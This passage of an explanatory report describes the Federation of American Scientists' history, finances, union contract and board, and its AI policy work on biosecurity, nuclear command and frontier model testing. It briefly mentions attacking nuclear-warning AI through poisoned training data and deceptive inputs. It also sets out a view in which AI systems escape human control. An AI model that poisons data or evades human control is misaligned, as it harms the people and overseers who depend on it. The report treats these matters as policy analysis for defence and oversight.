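The Nuclear Information Project continued with much the same method. In 2023 its researchers used satellite images and budget documents to argue that the United States was preparing RAF Lakenheath, an air base in England, to receive nuclear weapons. In November 2026 they were still publishing images of construction there. The project also writes the chapters on nuclear forces in the yearbook of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. In November 2025 the Carnegie Corporation gave FAS $500,000 to spend two years studying, with the British group BASIC, whether new technology could track mobile missile launchers and submarines. If it can, countries might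 no longer trust those weapons to survive a first strike.

The Project on Government Secrecy ended in 2021. Aftergood last appears among FAS's highest-paid staff on the FY2022 return, with pay of $138,877. No current team is dedicated to government secrecy. The Data Policy Institute is the closest successor because it also defends public access to government information. However, it tries to keep agencies collecting and releasing data that were already public, while Aftergood sought unreleased documents.

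Education no longer has a separate place in the organisation, though some of the work may continue. In FY2023 FAS co-led the Alliance for Learning Innovation, a coalition that lobbied for more federal research on schools, and counted a $30 million pilot programme among its successes. By the FY2024 return, Schapiro's title had changed from director of education and workforce to director of social innovation. Walton and the Wallace Foundation still gave the alliance a total of about $2.7 million in 2024.

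### The upheaval of 2025

Donald Trump's return to office disrupted both the agencies that FAS advised and the programmes that funded it. In his letter for the 2025 annual report, Correa called the changes in federal funding and priorities "seismic". He argued that the research system needed reform and that society's relationship with science was "due for a renewal". He rejected both waiting for the old system to return and accepting that science would become deeply partisan.

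Correa's practical examples were Isler's appointment and the purchase of MetroLab, which gave FAS a way to work with governments outside Washington. He also cited work on wildfires, extreme heat and AI. The approach was a sensible response to losing willing partners in federal agencies, but it did not address the loss of federal money. Correa did not discuss FAS's own finances in the letter.

The USDA agreement was the largest risk. On 15 July 2025 USDA announced that it was terminating the Regional Food Business Centers programme, which funded FAS's fellowships. By then FAS had spent about $11 million of the $39.1 million. It is unclear whether the fellowship agreement ended with the programme. If it did, FAS lost up to $28 million in expected funding, more than it had spent in all of FY2024. The foundation grants FAS won in 2025 and 2026 for data and nuclear research were far smaller.

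### The staff union

Before the upheaval, in June 2024, staff formed a union with the International Association of Machinists and Aerospace Workers (IAM). FAS recognised it voluntarily on 30 August (Federation of American Scientists, 2024). Formal negotiations began in January 2025. The two sides first used a method that starts from shared interests, then switched to conventional bargaining over pay and other economic terms. They reached a tentative two-year agreement in May 2026, which the union's 25 members then ratified.

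In its announcement of the contract, IAM (2026) wrote that the union had won it "despite significant financial and organizational challenges facing FAS throughout negotiations". The Federation of American Scientists (2026) did not mention any such challenges in its own announcement, and quoted Correa on "trust, transparency, accountability, and shared respect". IAM did not explain what the challenges were, but USDA ended its programme during the negotiations.

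The contract gives staff a grievance procedure, protection against dismissal without just cause and a ban on productivity surveillance. It keeps annual cost-of-living rises of 3%. FAS must give anyone it lays off at least two weeks' notice, or pay in its place, and pay for two months of their health cover. These layoff terms suggest that staff thought layoffs were possible, but such terms are common in union contracts, and FAS does not appear to have announced any layoffs. Fractional's *Federation of American Scientists*, a page of third-party estimates, put the workforce at roughly 110 in August 2026. If that is about right, the union covers less than a quarter of the workforce.

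### A new chair

Gilman Louie, a technology investor who has chaired the board since 2009, will step down at the end of 2026 and become chair emeritus, with an advisory role. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) announced on 30 October that Kumar Garg will take over as interim chair in January 2027.

Garg, who was elected to head the board, runs Renaissance Philanthropy, which organises donors around science and technology projects. Like Correa, he worked at OSTP, and he was an early supporter of the Day One Project. Matt Lira, who joined the board in 2026, advised the Republican House leaders Eric Cantor and Kevin McCarthy and worked in the White House Office of American Innovation during Trump's first term.

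The board had changed a great deal well before Correa arrived. The FY2015 tax return listed 18 members, including the physicist Richard Garwin and the nuclear scholar Scott Sagan. Ten directors left in September 2015, and by FY2024 the board had only eight members. One of Garg's first tasks will be to recruit more directors.

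## What has FAS done about artificial intelligence?

FAS began collecting proposals on AI in 2023, two years after Correa became chief executive, and by 2026 two of its teams were working on the subject. The Emerging Technology team works on AI policy in general, including frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). The Global Risk team studies how AI could worsen older dangers such as nuclear war and biological attack. FAS wants the government to be able to test frontier models itself, and it wants limits on their most dangerous capabilities and on their use in nuclear command. It has not endorsed a pause in AI development.

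### The first calls for proposals

FAS's work on AI started with biology. In 2023, ahead of an interim report from a congressional commission on biotechnology, FAS asked researchers and companies how the government should oversee AI in the life sciences. That December, FAS's *The Biorevolution is Underway* (2023) announced five recommendations. According to World Pharma Today's *American Scientist Federation Addresses AI Biosecurity Risks*, they covered topics including AI tools for biological design and the screening of synthetic DNA orders for sequences that could be dangerous.

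In 2024, FAS's *Share Your Ideas for AI Legislation* invited proposals that Congress could enact, on the grounds that most notable AI bills had sponsors from both parties. FAS published 15 memos and grouped them by theme in *New Legislative Proposals to Deploy Artificial Intelligence Strategically* (2024). Six were about schools, four about research and business, three about safety and public trust, and two about healthcare. At this stage FAS treated AI mainly as a technology that institutions needed help to use well. Only a few memos dealt with severe risks, such as one on an early warning system for AI-powered threats to national security.

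Not all the authors were new to policy. In *ARI Participates in Federation of American Scientists' AI Legislation Policy Sprint*, Robusto (2024) describes his memo on a national system for reporting AI incidents. He was a policy analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, so the sprint also gave professional advocates another outlet.

FAS and that group were already campaigning together. In April 2024 they and three other organisations sent a letter to Congress. It had more than 80 signatories and asked for full funding of the AI work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards (Federation of American Scientists, 2024). In September the House science committee approved three AI bills that FAS had endorsed, on research, small business and education, and sent them to the full House (Federation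 of American Scientists, 2024).

### The AI safety fellowship

FAS gave more attention to frontier AI through its AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship. Fellows write a memo on a specific safety problem and then push for the memo's adoption. More than 3,700 people applied for the latest round, according to FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). The selected fellows' projects include better testing of frontier models for government use, stronger protection against biological threats, and training the workforce needed to keep AI safe.

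The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) advertised an AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship running from 30 September 2026 to 28 February 2027. Fellows work about five hours a week and receive a $5,000 stipend. The fellowship is for people early or midway in their careers who know the technology or a related field but have little policy experience. FAS judges applicants partly on whether their idea has a believable route to adoption. Applications closed on 7 September. FAS did not name a funder in the advertisement.

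The new fellows will present their memos in Washington in late February 2027, so for now the 2025 cohort offers the only results. Six people took part from January to June that year, in partnership with the Aspen Institute, a policy nonprofit. Stephenson, Langevin and Gerhardt (2025), in *Policy Ideas for a Safer AI Future*, list the six memos they produced:

- standard tests for AI that the Pentagon buys, which its AI office and its Defense Innovation Unit would coordinate
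- a way to assess the risks of AI in nuclear command
- a national centre for AI reliability and security
- grants to help state and local governments deal with AI, which Congress would have to create
- more federal support for interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally
- a coordinated federal research effort on making AI secure and checking that it is reliable

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, a month after these memos. The plan supported work on interpretability and gave a prominent role to NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. FAS welcomed both, and wrote that a proposed set of tools to help agencies buy AI "closely mirrors" its own recommendation.

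The memos probably came too late to influence the plan much, but FAS had already recommended work on interpretability when the White House asked for comments in February. FAS has a stronger claim to have influenced the plan's support for "focused research organisations", a model it first published on in 2020. These are temporary teams that tackle one scientific problem too large for a university laboratory and too unprofitable for a company. FAS also warned that the plan would remain an aspiration without money, staff and deadlines, while the administration was cutting agencies.

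In a job advertisement titled *Senior Manager, AI Safety and Security Policy*, FAS says it has produced AI safety proposals that "have shaped government policy", but does not name them. The job was for one year, and any extension depended partly on funding.

### AI and biological threats

In June 2025, FAS's Global Risk team brought together more than 50 experts to discuss how AI changes biological risks. FAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) distinguishes between general chatbots, which may help people with little training plan and troubleshoot biological work, and specialised design tools, which may let experts attempt things that were previously beyond them.

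The experts were unsure how large either effect was, because laboratory work depends on practical skill that is hard to learn from text and because the evidence was out of date. One participant pointed out that research shaping policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and used models from 2022. FAS therefore listed a rapid federal testing capability among its policy options, along with tighter controls on access to risky tools and stronger DNA screening.

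The government has taken up DNA screening. The AI Action Plan called for every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen both sequences and customers, and for real enforcement. FAS had recommended screening since 2023, but it was one of several groups to do so. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* describes the measure as one of the center's own main recommendations. It traces the funding rule to an executive order by Biden, which Trump later revoked, and a further order that renewed the rule. Biden signed the first order in October 2023, before FAS published its recommendations.

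Screening is also the main example in a more ambitious proposal, FAS's *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026). In it, Sam Weiss Evans argues that the United States has no agency whose main job is to detect and prevent biological threats at home. He writes that the government follows a "whoops then fix" cycle, in which it waits for something to go wrong, adopts the most readily available solution and gives the task to whichever agency is convenient. Dozens of agencies now share the work, and each tends to look for the dangers that its existing tools can find.

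He argues that this system handles several new technologies badly, including AI, laboratories that customers operate over the internet, and gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population. For instance, an agency whose rules cover a fixed list of germs may have no way to deal with an AI model that helps design a new one. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* supports part of this diagnosis. No single federal law covers biosafety and biosecurity, and there are few enforceable penalties outside a programme for certain listed agents and toxins.

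Evans wants one federal agency to take charge. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, whose interim report prompted FAS's first call for ideas, unanimously recommended a consolidated capability in 2025. Congress would have to pass a law to set up a full agency. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, a bill introduced in 2026, would go only part of the way, since Section 6 would require the White House to identify gaps and overlaps and write a plan to address them.

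Evans estimates that such an agency would have introduced DNA screening in 18 months, while the existing system has spent two decades on it. His figure is a guess, and a new agency would need time to get staff, legal powers and the cooperation of the agencies that lost work to it. He argues more convincingly against the present arrangement than for the claim that a single agency would be so much faster.

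### AI and nuclear weapons

Global Risk did much of its AI work with the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit best known for a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Global Risk Nexus Project* (2025) lists six workshop reports, on nuclear command, military AI, biology, cyber attacks, artificial general intelligence and nuclear risk. FLI funded the workshops and the reports. Jon Wolfsthal, the nuclear policy specialist who directed Global Risk, led the project at first. He had left the post by March 2026, and the associate director, Yong-Bee Lim, completed the project.

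The series began in February 2025 with a workshop for 30 people on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the network through which the United States detects an attack and the president orders a nuclear strike. According to FAS's *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the military already used older, rule-based AI to combine warning data from several sources. Participants knew of no official guidance on where more advanced AI should be used. They saw little danger in using it for maintenance and logistics, and much more in war planning, targeting and advice to decision-makers.

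Supporters of AI in nuclear command argue that it could give a president more time to decide by analysing warning data faster. The participants were not convinced, because faster analysis might instead encourage leaders to act faster, and the government could also gain time by changing its nuclear doctrine. FAS recommended that officials compare AI with such alternatives before adopting it. They have some time to do this because much of the present network is too old to run modern AI.

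One of the 2025 fellows proposed a way to fill the gap in guidance. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* is the resulting memo. Suppose that the military wants a new AI tool to combine satellite and radar data and warn of missile launches. The fellow's plan would work roughly like this:

1. Five bodies write the rules for assessing such tools. They are two Pentagon policy offices, the research agency DARPA, Strategic Command, which directs US nuclear forces, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the warheads.
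2. Testers measure how often the tool reports something false. They use data close to what it would meet in service, some of it secret, because a good score on a public test may not carry over.
3. They then give the tool to human operators under realistic conditions, including when the operators are tired, distracted or under pressure, to see whether people trust it too much.
4. They attack it, for example by corrupting its training data or feeding it deceptive inputs, and watch how both the software and the operators respond.
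5. The Pentagon's AI office and Strategic Command apply the rules to the results. DARPA and the AI office also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, the body that oversees the arsenal, so that it has AI specialists when it considers new systems.

The test with operators matters most, because the law already addresses the simpler danger of a machine launching weapons by itself. Under Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. But an officer who approves whatever the screen recommends would formally meet that standard without exercising any judgement.

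The Pentagon does not appear to have adopted the framework. In March 2026, FAS still listed a purpose-built testing regime for nuclear AI among its policy options. Senator Elissa Slotkin has introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would ban the use of AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). The fellow was more concerned with the warnings and advice people receive before they decide.

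More than 60 people attended a second nuclear roundtable in February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) sorts the possible uses of AI into eight groups, from weapons research to directing forces, and recommends judging each use by what the system does and what role it leaves to people. FAS also wants "firebreaks", so that a tool bought for maintenance or analysis cannot be used in decision-making without a new review. One panellist argued that delay can be valuable in a crisis because it leaves time for diplomacy. The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026, by contrast, is to adopt AI faster.

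Some outsiders think this field exaggerates the danger. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* compares the fear to a film cliché and notes that funders, including FLI, have put millions of dollars into research on it. FAS has not answered the article directly, but the objection applies less to its nuclear work than the article's title might suggest, because much of that work concerns people who trust machines too readily. The point about funding is harder to dismiss, because a funder that chooses the subject can influence which risks receive attention, even though FAS states in each report that the views are the authors' own.

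The Arms Control Association goes further than FAS in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, which calls on nuclear-armed states to give up plans for prompt retaliation and to declare that their weapons exist only to deter nuclear attack. It also calls for regular reports and independent audits of AI in nuclear operations. FAS concentrates on the AI tools and on small steps towards international norms, which governments may accept more easily. But if the main danger is a rushed decision, changing plans for prompt retaliation could reduce the risk more than testing the software.

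### How FAS thinks about AI risk as a whole

The project with FLI ended in May 2026 with the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which draws on workshops with more than 300 people. It uses a standard formula from national security:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat means the people or groups who might cause harm, and their intentions and abilities. Vulnerability means the weaknesses that let them succeed, in technology, institutions or how people work with machines. Consequence means the damage that follows. AI can increase all three at once by giving attackers new abilities, adding complicated systems that operators do not fully understand, and leaving less time to respond to failures. Because risk is the product of the three, doubling each would make the risk eight times as large.

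The formula is more useful as a checklist than as a calculation, because nobody has reliable numbers to put into it. It also works best when its terms are separate, and FAS acknowledges that with AI they may not be. For example, if people lost control of a very powerful system, weak oversight would have turned the system into the threat.

FAS describes three views of what kind of technology AI will turn out to be, without choosing one. On the "mirage" view, AI is overhyped and the main dangers are fraud, wasted investment and premature use. On the "normal technology" view, AI is powerful but manageable, like electricity or steam. On the "autonomous power" view, today's models could lead to systems that escape human control. FAS relies mostly on the last two and looks for policies that would make sense under either. It also urges policymakers to ask whether evidence that could settle which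 view is right will arrive in time to act on it.

### What FAS asks for on frontier AI

FAS wants agencies to have enough technical staff and access to judge AI companies' claims for themselves. It also asks for better tests, monitoring after release, secure storage of models, incident reporting, and independent review of high-risk uses. It wants the government to track warning signs, including AI that automates AI research.

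Its memo on Trump's Executive Order 14409 makes a specific request based on part of this. The order created a voluntary scheme for testing the hacking abilities of frontier models. If a model meets a secret threshold, the government asks the developer for up to 30 days of access before the model goes to "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure. The National Security Agency (NSA) helps to set the threshold and decides which models meet it. The order does not define who qualifies as a trusted partner.

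The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Pentagon hand the testing to federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. They would run the tests on secure computers and report to the NSA's director, who would still make the final decision. The memo puts the cost at $30–75 million in the first year. NIST would separately publish criteria for trusted partners, so that access would not depend on existing relationships with the government or the developers.

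CAISI already tests models, but the memo rejects it as an alternative because it has too little money and staff to complete enough tests in 30 days, and because the order keeps authority with national security agencies. The research centres are independent of AI companies, but the Pentagon sponsors them and the NSA is part of the Pentagon. They could catch technical mistakes but would be a weaker check on a decision the Pentagon badly wanted. The memo concedes that they are "not perfectly insulated".

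FAS also wants to preserve the states' power to regulate AI. It opposed attempts in Congress to override state AI laws while no federal standards existed, and it criticised the AI Action Plan's threat to withhold federal AI funding from states whose rules the administration disliked. In May 2026 it gave an award to Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, in part for defeating a ten-year block on state AI laws. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who had introduced a bill to set up an AI risk evaluation programme in the Department of Energy, also won.

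FAS has been more cautious about proposals to stop or slow AI development. Announcing the new fellows in October 2026, Clara Langevin mentioned a bipartisan bill that could let the government shut down dangerous AI systems, and a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for "pacing the frontier". She endorsed neither, and wrote that no single proposal could address every challenge. FAS has not backed the pause that its funder, FLI, had called for, which suggests that FLI did not dictate its conclusions. Its closest recommendation to a pause, in *Converging Risks*, is to delay or restrict broad access to capabilities that help attackers more than defenders. Developers could still train more powerful models under that recommendation.
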